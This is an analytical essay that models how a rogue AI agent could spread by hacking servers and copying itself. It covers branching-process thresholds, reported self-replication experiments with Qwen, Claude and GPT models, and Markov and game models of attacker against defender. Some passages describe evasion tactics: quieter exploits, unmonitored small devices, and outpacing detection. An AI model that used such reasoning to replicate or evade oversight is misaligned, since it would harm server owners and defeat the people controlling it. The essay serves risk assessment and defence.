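In the server example, each success produces a copy that can attack further servers, so the number of attempts, N, depends on how many earlier attempts worked. A branching process models this kind of growth. Each copy independently produces a random number of new copies before the defender shuts it down, and each new copy does the same.

If a copy makes 50 attempts on average before shutdown, and each succeeds with probability 0.029, it leaves an average of m = 50 × 0.029 = 1.45 new copies. The population grows on average if m is above one, but a particular founder may still leave none by chance.

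Let q be the chance that a founder's line dies out, meaning that the founder and all its descendants eventually disappear. If the founder leaves k new copies, all k of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability q^k. When a copy makes many attempts that each have a small chance of success, the number of successes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which gives k successes a probability of e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Averaging q^k over this distribution gives

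q = e^(−m(1 − q))

One solution is always q = 1. If m is above one, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance of extinction. For m = 1.45, that chance is 0.45.

| Average attempts before shutdown | New copies per copy (m) | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that ten independent lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 1.16 | 74% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1.45 | 45% | 0.04% |
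| 100 | 2.90 | 7% | practically zero |

A population can keep growing only if its copies each make more than 1/0.029 = 34.5 attempts before shutdown, the average number needed for one success. Below this threshold, the population always dies out eventually. At 30 attempts, a founder still leaves an average of 6.7 descendants across all generations, and each may do damage.

The threshold makes partial defences more valuable than they seem from the formula for repeated attempts. Suppose the defender lowers p from 0.029 to 0.02. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works falls only from 94.7% to 86.7%. But a copy that makes 50 attempts now leaves one new copy on average instead of 1.45, and a line that averages exactly one new copy per copy is also certain to die out. The defender could get the same result by shutting copies down after 34 attempts instead of 50.

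Sharing lessons can raise m above the threshold of 1, so that the population is no longer certain to die out. If each copy makes 30 attempts and lessons from other copies raise p from 0.029 to 0.04, m rises from 0.87 to 1.2, and each founder's line has a 31% chance of surviving.

The 45% chance that a line dies out depends on how much the number of attempts varies between copies. The Poisson distribution fits if every copy makes about 50 attempts. If shutdown is instead equally likely after every attempt, some copies are shut down after a few attempts and others make hundreds. The average is still 1.45 new copies and the threshold stays the same, but the chance that a line dies out rises to 1/1.45, or 69%. The chance that ten independent founders all fail then rises from 0.04% to 2.4%.

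After ten generations, a founder with m = 1.45 has 41 living descendants on average, or about 75 if its line has survived that long. Growth can't continue at this rate forever, because copies run out of suitable servers. Suppose they choose servers at random and waste their attempts on those that already hold a copy. Each copy leaves just one new copy on average when 31% of the servers are occupied, so the population settles around that level. If owners also repair their servers after removing a copy, so that no server is taken twice, the population eventually dies out. By then it has reached a share z of the servers that satisfies

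1 − z = e^(−1.45z)

This is the extinction equation with q = 1 − z, so z is 55%.

### A countermeasure that removes every copy

With m = 1.45, ten independent founders almost always leave a surviving population. But copies of one model are rarely fully independent. If the defenders have a 30% chance of finding a single countermeasure that removes every copy, the chance of extinction is at least 30%, however many founders there are.

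The likelihood of such a countermeasure depends on what the copies have in common. A software patch would stop copies that all rely on one flaw. It would do less against the program that University of Toronto researchers describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week and looked for different flaws as it spread, so patching one flaw could not stop it.

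Copies may still depend on a common service. In some experiments at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI and security, agents downloaded a model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on. A download site can block a file for everyone. But most successful agents in those experiments copied the weights directly, and those copies needed nothing from outside. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped together because they all depended on a test that OpenAI was running. Copies on servers in several countries would have no such single point of failure.

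### Copies that install copies

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade tested whether real models can complete the whole cycle. Each run started with an agent on one machine and a web application with a security flaw on another. In a single prompt, Palisade told the agent to break in, find login details and install a working model on the target, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new model answered queries.

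The Qwen models, which have open weights that anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | What it installed | Success if the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
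| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. The rates without refusals are probably the relevant ones for a rogue agent, because an agent already trying to spread has presumably not refused.

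Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target, seemingly the difficult part, in 30 of 47 runs but finished only nine copies. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying phase to practical problems, such as transfers timing out or the agent running out of room in its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). If the agent could save its progress and retry the copying phase once, with the same 30% chance of success, the overall success rate would rise from 19% to 33%.

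Air and colleagues also tested whether the new copies could attack further machines. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, and its copies succeeded in 9% against a second and 6% against a third. Each target had a different flaw. With one run per target, the full chain would therefore have succeeded about once in 930 attempts. To avoid this problem, the researchers saved the machine's state after a success and started many new runs from there, but a real agent wouldn't have that saved state.

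They then ran a chain without this help, giving Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy found its own way into the next machine, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. Three successes in a row would happen only about one time in 27 at the 33% success rate from the main test, so we can't tell from this single chain how often a copy would get that far.

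### From weak targets to real servers

If every server were as weak as Palisade's targets, the growth threshold would be very low. Copies that succeed on 19% of attempts would need to average more than 5.2 attempts each before shutdown, and copies that succeed on 81% would need more than 1.2, compared with 34.5 in the server example.

But Air and colleagues deliberately chose easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. The application also stored login details for the machine itself, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had a graphics processor (GPU) that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

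The share of servers that resemble the test targets can change the threshold by orders of magnitude. If only one in 1,000 of the servers an agent tries were like those targets, an 81% success rate would become 0.081%, and a copy would need to make over 1,200 attempts before shutdown. Most of these attempts could be quick, because an agent can often rule out an unsuitable server early, but they would leave traces on many machines.

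According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade's public simulator uses the success rates and replication times from the tests and assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so it leaves out the search for them. With the figures for Opus, it projects 13,000 copies within 12 hours, which Palisade calls an upper limit and not a realistic forecast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, succeeds 81% of the time and never shuts down, one copy becomes 1.81^16, or about 13,300, in 12 hours.

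Another 12 hours at this rate would produce over 170 million copies, so the assumption of unlimited targets can hold only briefly. The assumed success rate is also too high for the copies in the tests, because Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time. If every copy succeeded at that rate, there would be 16 copies after 12 hours instead of 13,300. To spread at the higher rate, Opus would have to obtain its own weights and find machines that could run it.

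Outside experts raise similar objections in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They point out that the models followed a prompt to replicate rather than deciding to do so, and that the researchers had made the target systems vulnerable. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence sees the hacks as a series of fairly standard break-in techniques, and worries more about criminals using such agents than about models spreading on their own initiative. He considers self-replication by a model as powerful as Claude Mythos infeasible for now because of the computing power it needs. The smaller Qwen models, however, ran on a single GPU that costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

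The experts also expect an agent to attract attention when it moves hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that their agents used several methods to make them. The objection is probably right for an ordinary office network, but it is weaker for the servers with powerful GPUs that such an agent needs, because many of them receive large models anyway.

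Air and colleagues add that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That would leave time for 240 to 480 replications in a row. But the ten-day figure comes from a 2024 industry report, and a model that occupies a costly GPU may well be easier to notice than the average intruder.

A smaller model could avoid such machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence, but only in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may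 soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman think small models may reach the stronger models' level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

They expect such a population to take days to double, while the copies in Palisade's simulator double in under an hour. Slow growth gives defenders more time, but it doesn't mean that the population is below the threshold. Whether it is depends on how many new copies each copy makes before it is shut down, and a copy on a TV box that nobody monitors might run for months. If the population doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

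## Attack graphs and Markov models

Restarts, saved progress and detection have each needed a separate formula so far. A single model can cover all three if its nodes represent the agent's possible situations, instead of goals and subgoals as in an attack tree. In an attack graph, at least in its original form, each node is a state, meaning a complete description of the situation, including what the attacker holds. Each arrow is an action or event that leads from one state to another.

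An attack tree cannot show an attacker going back. In a graph of states, an arrow can lead from a state to itself, when an attempt fails and nothing changes, or to an earlier state, when the agent loses its access. An action's chance of success can also depend on the state, so the graph can show that a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it.

### Graphs generated from a network

Security teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and colleagues, 2002) calls this impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. Its method uses a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for any that break a given rule. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

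In their example, an intruder on the internet wants full control of a database machine without setting off an alarm. A firewall separates the intruder from that machine and one other. The state records the services and flaws on each machine, which machines can connect to or trust each other, the intruder's level of access to each, and whether an alarm has gone off. The intruder has four possible actions, each with conditions and effects. A remote login, for instance, works only if the target trusts the machine the intruder is using. A login from outside triggers an alarm, but a login between the two inner machines does not, because nothing monitors that connection. The risk of detection therefore depends on what the intruder already controls.

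The analyst gives the model checker the rule that the intruder never gets full control undetected. A standard model checker returns one sequence of actions that breaks the rule. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to return all such sequences as a graph, which contains only states from which the intruder can still succeed. The graph covers every attack possible in the model, but it omits attacks that require an action the analyst left out.

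In a basic attack graph, an action succeeds whenever its conditions hold. For the server example, the graph would show that an agent can get from outside to a lasting copy, but not how likely this is.

### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph adds probabilities. Its nodes are usually statements that can be true or false, such as "the agent has access", and each node has a table of its probabilities given the states of the nodes that lead to it. Kordy and colleagues reproduce a small example in which the analyst uses these tables to calculate how likely an attacker is to exploit each flaw in a test network.

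The analyst can then enter evidence. In the server example, suppose an alarm sounds 80% of the time if the agent has got in and 5% of the time if it hasn't. Before any alarm, the probability of access is 0.145. After one, it is

0.145 × 0.8 / (0.145 × 0.8 + 0.855 × 0.05) = 0.73

The probability of a lasting copy rises with it, from 0.029 to 0.146, if the owner does nothing. Evidence of a break-in can also be used to infer how the agent got in. If the owner finds the agent inside, and the agent tries the credential only after the flaw fails, there is a 69% chance that it came in through the flaw.

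A Bayesian network can't contain loops, because a fact's probability would then depend on itself. It therefore can't directly show an agent that gets in, loses access and gets in again. An analyst can show this by drawing the whole network once for each day, so that access on Tuesday depends on access on Monday, but the graph grows with every day covered.

### The server example as a Markov chain

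A Markov chain has no trouble with loops. It consists of states and a fixed probability for each move between them, and the next state depends only on the current one. The server example needs five:

- Outside: the agent has no access.
- Inside: it has access, but the model isn't running.
- Running: the model runs but would not yet survive a restart.
- Established: the agent has its lasting copy.
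- Lost: the defender has blocked the agent for good.

As before, suppose a failed try alerts the defender with probability d = 0.1. This time, the defender permanently blocks a detected agent only half the time. Otherwise it removes the agent, which starts again from outside.

From outside, a try at access works with probability 0.145. It fails unnoticed with probability 0.855 × 0.9 = 0.7695, and it fails and alerts the defender with probability 0.0855. Half of that last figure, 0.04275, leads to the lost state and the other half back outside. The agent therefore remains outside with probability 0.7695 + 0.04275 = 0.81225. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the transition matrix:

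| From | To outside | To inside | To running | To established | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0.81225 | 0.145 | 0 | 0 | 0.04275 |
| Inside | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Running | 0.03 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Established | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Established and lost are absorbing states, which the chain never leaves. Let Q be the part of the matrix that covers moves among the other three states. Multiplying Q by itself k times gives the probability of being in each of these states after k tries. Adding up all the powers therefore gives the average number of tries the agent makes from each state before the chain ends:

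N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here N is the fundamental matrix, not the number of attempts, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number one. The formula is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). For the server example it gives:

| Starting state | Tries from outside | Tries from inside | Tries from running | Total tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 5.80 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 8.98 |
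| Inside | 0.61 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 4.74 |
| Running | 0.38 | 0.10 | 2.28 | 2.76 |

An agent that starts outside makes 1.66 tries from the running state on average, and each leads to the established state with probability 0.4. Its chance of success is therefore 1.66 × 0.4, or 0.664. It makes 9.0 tries in total on average before it either succeeds or is blocked for good.

The race formula gives a 0.497 chance of success before the first detection. If half of all detected agents can start over, the overall chance is 0.497 / (0.497 + 0.503 × 0.5), which is again 0.664. This shortcut works because every detected agent that isn't blocked returns to the same state. The chain can also handle less tidy cases, such as an agent that loses its access whenever the model doesn't survive a restart, even if nobody notices. The analyst only has to change the running row so that it leads outside with probability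 0.57 and never back to running. The chance of success then falls to 0.497, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence, and the average number of tries rises to 13.2.

The chain can also show progress over time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies a standard formula to AI agents' task runs, in which R holds each state's probability of moving directly to success:

P(success within n tries) = starting row of (I − Qⁿ) N R

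For the server example, this gives 2.9% after three tries and 42.7% after ten. The 2.9% matches the static tree's result because an agent with only three tries must succeed at every stage on its first try.

If the defender never blocked anyone for good, the agent could never reach the lost state, and it would be certain to succeed eventually. Success is also certain in any finite chain where the attacker's goal is the only absorbing state and the agent can reach it from every other state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models AI agents that drift from mild to critical risk and finally to a safety violation, which is the only absorbing state. It concludes that every agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from the structure of the model, whatever the agents are like. The paper also calculates the probability of a violation within a limited number of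 steps, which is more informative.

### Adding time

Tries can take different amounts of time. Suppose a try at access takes one hour and a try at starting the model takes two. Testing whether the model survives a restart takes 24 hours, because the server restarts once a day. Multiplying the entries in the first row of the fundamental matrix by these times gives an average total of 5.80 × 1 + 1.53 × 2 + 1.66 × 24, or about 49 hours, over 80% of it in the last stage.

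A continuous-time Markov chain replaces the probability of each move with a rate, the chance that it happens per unit of time. If several events could happen next, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Suppose a restart test takes 24 hours on average, and a defender who searches the server regularly takes 100 hours on average to find the running model. The probability that the defender finds the model before the test ends is (1/100) / (1/100 + 1/24), or 19%. The agent can now be found while it waits, whereas in the earlier chain only a failed try could expose it.

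Waiting times in a continuous-time Markov chain are exponential, so a step that has already run for ten hours has the same expected time remaining as when it began. This is reasonable for guessing passwords but not for copying a large file. *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by giving each leaf of an attack tree its own small chain. A file transfer can be modeled as ten short exponential stages in a row, which makes its total duration much more predictable. The method then combines the leaves into a distribution for the duration of the whole attack, in which an OR node takes as long as its fastest child.

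These small chains contain no loops. A step's rate can include retries of that step, but the tree can't represent an agent going back to an earlier leaf after being detected late in the attack.

*Beyond Attack Trees* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) applies Boolean logic driven Markov processes to security. These are closer to the server chain. The analyst still draws a tree, but each leaf is a small Markov process that can be idle or active, and special arrows called triggers switch leaves on. In the server example, the leaf for starting the model would stay idle until the agent had access. A later version adds detection, which can change the rates of the attacker's remaining steps. The analyst gets some of the flexibility of a Markov chain without drawing every state.

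### When the attacker chooses

In a Markov chain, the analyst decides in advance what the agent does in each state. In a Markov decision process, each state offers several actions with their own probabilities, and the agent picks one. The value V of a state is the agent's chance of success if it always chooses well from there:

V(state) = highest value, over all actions, of the sum of P(next state) × V(next state)

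Value iteration solves this by starting with a value of one for the goal and zero for every other state, then applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, each state's value is the best chance of success from that state with n tries left.

Suppose the agent wants access to the server and any detection ends the campaign. A try at the flaw works with probability 0.10, and a failure alerts the defender 10% of the time. A try at the credential works with probability 0.05, but a failure alerts the defender only 2% of the time. The agent can try either as often as it likes. With n tries left, its best chance is the larger of

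flaw: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 × V(n − 1)

credential: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 × V(n − 1)

The agent's best plan is to try the credential, which is quieter, while it has nine or more tries left, and to use the noisy flaw when it has eight or fewer. With 50 tries, this plan gets the agent in 71% of the time, compared with 53% if it uses only the flaw.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, uses value iteration to calculate an intruder's chance of success on an attack graph, so that administrators can compare security measures by how much each one lowers that chance. The method doesn't need a probability for every transition, which is useful because there may be no data on new flaws.

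Decision processes can also include time and cost. In *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms*, Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2022) study defenders who regularly change the system, for example by giving a server a new network address every 20 minutes. These changes can make an attacker's knowledge out of date even if nobody has noticed the attack. Ballot and colleagues calculate the attacker's fastest or cheapest strategy for different intervals between changes, since changing the system too often disrupts normal users.

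In the server example without detection, suppose such changes send the agent back outside after 20% of its failures at the later stages. It then needs 15.9 tries on average instead of 11.4, still far fewer than the 42.0 it would need if every failure sent it back. In this example, the changes would therefore have to be frequent to slow the agent much.

### When the attacker doesn't know the state

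A real agent often doesn't know which state it is in. It may not know whether the server has the flaw, whether it has entered a decoy, or whether the defender has noticed it. A partially observable Markov decision process represents this uncertainty with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The agent updates its belief after every observation. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) reports that research on planning attacks has moved from simple shortest-path models towards more expressive ones, including partially observable Markov decision processes.

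Suppose one server in five has the flaw, and the exploit works half the time on those that do. The first try works with probability 0.10, as in the tree. After one failure, the probability that the server has the flaw falls from 20% to 11%, and the second try works with probability 0.056. After two failures, the third works with probability 0.029. If the credential works with probability 0.05 on every try and is equally noisy, the agent should try the exploit twice and use only the credential after that. If it knew the server had the flaw, it would keep trying the exploit.

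The drawback is that a belief can take infinitely many values, even with only a few states. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute for models much larger than this example.

### Too many states or too few

The server chain needs only five states because it covers a single server. If an agent can have no access, user access or full control on each of 20 machines, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, before counting alarms or stolen passwords. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and Varunsegar puts the practical limit for listing every state at about 20 machines.

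One solution is to give each fact its own node instead of each combination of facts. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of graph for this reason and calls it an attribute graph. For 20 machines with three levels of access each, the graph needs only 60 nodes for access. But it works best if the attacker never loses anything it has gained, because the graph then doesn't have to record which facts are true at the same time. That makes it a poor fit for an agent that the defender keeps evicting.

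A model can also have too few states. Varunsegar used a language model to translate known attack techniques into conditions and effects, and a conventional planning program to link them into attacks. One resulting plan passed every formal check but would have failed in practice, because it treated having administrator rights on a Windows machine as the same as being able to use them over the network. In a test, the same command with the same credentials failed until the researcher changed one Windows setting.

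### Knowledge as part of the state

In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. If the agent learns from failures, "outside after no failures" and "outside after three failures" must therefore be separate states. In the earlier case, where the chance of passing a stage doubles after every failure until it reaches one, access needs four states, starting the model needs two and surviving a restart needs three, so nine states replace the original three. If a detected agent can start again outside and remembers everything, the chain needs up to 72 states, because each state must include how much the agent has learned about every stage. Including what the defender has learned would multiply the number again.

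In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four language models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable machine 100 times. In 49% of its runs, GPT-4o-mini found login details on the machine's file server and tried them on its remote login service. The chance of getting in probably depends on whether the model has found those details, so the state should include this as well as the fact that the model is attacking the login service.

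An analyst can test whether a chain needs more memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits chains to records of agents' runs and checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. It also compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the data. On 15 simulated data sets in which the next state depended on the last two, the memory test always detected the problem, but the comparison of run lengths never did. A chain can therefore match the observed success times and still be wrong about how the agent succeeds, which would matter to a defender who wants to know the effect of closing one route. The researchers used only simulated and controlled data, so they haven't shown how often real agents pass the memory test.

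### Missing data

Every arrow in a chain needs a probability or a rate, and there are often no measurements to base it on. *Predictive Cyber-security Analytics Framework* (2015) uses scores from CVSS, a public standard that rates how easy a software flaw is to exploit. It divides each flaw's score by the sum of the scores for all moves out of the same state. If the only moves out of a state exploit two flaws with scores of 8 and 2, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

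I think these numbers can at most show which flaw an attacker would choose. Scores of 4 and 1 would give the same probabilities, even though both flaws would be harder to exploit. Since the probabilities add up to one, they don't include the chance of a failed attempt unless the analyst adds it separately.

Erdem measured transition probabilities directly, and his results show how easily such probabilities can mislead. After GPT-4o-mini attacked the login service, it attacked the same service on the next turn 31% of the time. But the test software pushed models to move on after three turns in the same phase of the attack, so this figure partly describes the software. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to stay in a "refused" state with probability 0.878. These apparent refusals were described as safety refusals in an early draft, but the logs showed that all 91 were overload errors from Anthropic's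 servers. The errors also became more common during the test. Claude broke into the web application in 84% of its first 50 runs and only 54% of the next 50, and a Markov chain with fixed probabilities would have averaged the two periods.

### Counting copies by state

A population makes the state explosion much worse. If 100 copies attack separate servers and each copy can be in any of the five states, there are 5^100 combinations, a number with 70 digits. But if the copies are interchangeable, the analyst only needs to know how many are outside, inside, running, established and lost, and there are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 copies among five states.

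An analyst who needs only averages can track five numbers: the average number of copies in each of the three unfinished states, and the average numbers that have succeeded and been lost. The analyst starts with 100 copies outside and multiplies these numbers by the transition matrix once per round of tries. After ten rounds, about 43 copies have succeeded, 27 are lost and 31 are still trying (these add up to 101 because of rounding).

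These averages hold even if the copies share a cause of failure, as long as each copy's probabilities match the matrix, but the actual number of successes may then be far from 43. The analyst can represent a shared cause by adding a state for the whole population, such as whether the defender has found a countermeasure, and using a different matrix for each value of that state. The probabilities can also depend on the counts, for example if fewer free servers remain as more copies succeed.

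*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses counts to study how a compromise spreads between two types of AI agent. The paper arranges the average numbers of new compromises in a matrix:

| Compromised agent | New compromises of type 1 | New compromises of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | a | b |
| Type 2 | c | d |

The numbers count new compromises before the defender removes the agent that caused them, so they extend the average m of a branching process to two types (d is not the detection probability here). If a and d are both below one, neither type can keep the spread going by itself. The compromise still grows on average if

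b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the paper's baseline case, b × c is 0.220 and the right-hand side is 0.1375, so the compromise spreads. With stronger controls, the two sides are 0.008 and 0.572, and the compromise dies out. The paper states that these values are assumptions, but the condition holds for any values of a and d below one. For a rogue agent, the two types could be copies on powerful servers and copies on small devices. A defender who measured growth separately on each type would miss the danger if copies on one type of machine mostly produced new copies on the other.

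### Attack graphs for AI agents

Much of the recent work on attack graphs and AI treats agents as targets. Gandhi and colleagues model a three-agent travel planner. The attacker asks the first agent to favour a malicious website, the second agent reads instructions hidden on that site, and the third adds a dangerous location to the itinerary. Gandhi and colleagues rank such paths by multiplying the risk scores along each one and keeping the highest score where several routes meet. Static attack trees use much the same arithmetic, and it doesn't show how the odds change if the attacker rewrites a failed request.

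*AgentLens* (2026) checks which weaknesses in an agent's software an attacker could exploit. It models the agent's components as a graph and looks for a route from an external input to a critical operation, taking the agent's safeguards into account. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines attack–defence trees with CVSS scores.

Other researchers use language models to build attack graphs. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes systems that build them from threat reports and flowcharts. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) prompts a model to extract an attack graph from logs and avoid loops. A graph without loops is easier to analyse, but it can't show an attacker returning to an earlier state.

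The graph in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to what an analyst needs to model a learning attacker. It records an agent's current goals, the information the agent is working with and the feedback from its actions, as well as its tools and code. The graph is meant to help auditors trace how a risk arose and spread. To predict a rogue agent's next move, an analyst would also need probabilities that depend on those records and would have to group them into far fewer states.

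## Games between attacker and defender

In a Markov decision process, only the agent makes choices. The analyst decides in advance how often the defender notices a failed attempt and what happens then. A real defender also makes choices, often by anticipating the attacker's next move. An attempt's chance of success then depends on both sides' strategies, so the analyst has to treat the attack as a game.

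### Trees with two players

Attack–defence trees include the moves of both sides. The defender can add countermeasures, the attacker can attack those countermeasures, and so on. In the server example, the owner could respond to the stolen credential by changing the password, and the agent could then steal the new one.

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010), in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent*, proved that attack–defense trees can express exactly as much as a simple class of games in which two players take turns and exactly one wins. In the tree, each player chooses which basic actions to take, and an attack succeeds if its steps are in place and its countermeasure isn't. A player can win if some choice of actions works whatever the opponent does.

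Kordy and colleagues translate games into trees and trees into games without changing who can win. When they turn a game into a tree, each choice becomes an OR node with one option per move, and the opponent's possible replies to a move become countermeasures to that option.

This equivalence covers only winning and losing. It has no probabilities, so it can't represent a patch that works most of the time or an owner who monitors the server only on some days. The owner can also take every countermeasure in the tree at once, while a real owner may have time for just one.

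An ordinary attack tree can also describe a game. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko, 2022) leaves the tree unchanged and adds a separate model of what the attacker and defender can do. In the older reading it starts from, an attack exists if some sequence of events leads to the goal, even if the attacker needs luck. The paper instead requires the attacker to have a strategy that reaches the goal whatever the defender does.

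In one example, a thief wants to enter a building through one of two doors without being seen. A guard can watch only one door at a time and needs a moment to walk between them. If the thief has to use a particular door, there is no sure way in, because the guard may stay there. But a thief who can use either door can wait until the guard is at one and then enter through the other.

The OR rule can't reproduce this result. With a guaranteed chance of zero for each door, the rule gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for the two together, but the thief is certain to get in. Brihaye and colleagues conclude that no method can work out an OR node's winning strategies from those of its branches alone. Most computer scientists also believe that deciding whether the attacker has any winning strategy is harder than deciding whether a lucky sequence exists, because the first problem is PSPACE-complete and the second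 is NP-complete.

### A small game with probabilities

Suppose the server's owner has time to either patch software or monitor logins, and the agent uses either the software flaw or the stolen credential. An attempt's chance of success depends on both choices. These numbers are invented and separate from the earlier 0.029.

| | Owner patches | Owner monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the flaw | 0.02 | 0.10 |
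| Agent uses the credential | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If the owner always patches, the agent will use the credential and succeed with probability 0.08. If the owner always monitors, the agent will use the flaw and succeed with probability 0.10. The owner can do better by choosing at random. If the owner patches with probability q, the agent's chances are

flaw: 0.02q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 − 0.08q

credential: 0.08q + 0.03(1 − q) = 0.03 + 0.05q

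The larger of the two probabilities is lowest when they are equal, at q = 0.07/0.13, or 54%. Each route then works with probability 0.057. By the same reasoning, the agent should use the flaw with probability 0.05/0.13, or 38%, which gives it a 0.057 chance of success whether the owner patches or monitors. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

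If both sides choose afresh each time and neither learns anything, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.943^20, or 69%.

A static tree with one fixed value per leaf would mislead the owner here. Suppose the owner has always monitored logins, so past attempts suggest a success probability of 0.10 for the flaw and 0.03 for the credential. The analyst estimates that a patch would lower the flaw's value to 0.02, so the agent's best chance of success would appear to be 0.03. But while patching, the owner no longer monitors logins, so the agent switches to the credential and succeeds with probability 0.08.

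The frequency of each kind of attack can also mislead. Suppose a partial fix halves the flaw's chance of success against a monitoring owner, from 0.10 to 0.05. At the new equilibrium, the agent succeeds less often (0.0425) but uses the flaw 62.5% of the time instead of 38%. It uses the flaw more because the owner now monitors more, and the flaw is still the better route against monitoring. A catalogue of past attacks would show use of the flaw rising just after the fix had made it less useful.

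### When the defender commits first

The equilibrium above assumes that both sides choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it. This order often fits security better, because an attacker can study a target before acting. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used such games to plan their patrols.

In the small game, the owner loses nothing by announcing that it patches 54% of the time, since each route works with probability 0.057. But it must keep each day's choice secret. An agent that could see the choice would always pick the better route and succeed with probability 0.089. If the owner chose only once for all 20 attempts and the agent found out, the agent's chance of at least one success would be 84%.

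When the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, the defender can gain by committing to a strategy. Suppose a lasting copy is worth $100 to the agent and each attempt costs the agent $4. An attempt works 10% of the time on an unmonitored day and never on a monitored one. The defender pays $20 for each day of monitoring and loses $1,000 to each successful attack.

If both choose at the same time, the owner monitors 60% of the time and the agent attacks on 20% of days. The owner's costs average $20 a day. If the owner instead commits to monitoring slightly more than 60% of the time, and the agent believes this, attacking is no longer worthwhile. The agent then stays away, and the owner's costs fall to about $12 a day.

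The regular system changes that Ballot and colleagues study follow the same order, because the defender fixes the schedule first.

### Games that move between states

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to two players. In each state, each player chooses an action, and the two actions together determine the probability of each possible next state.

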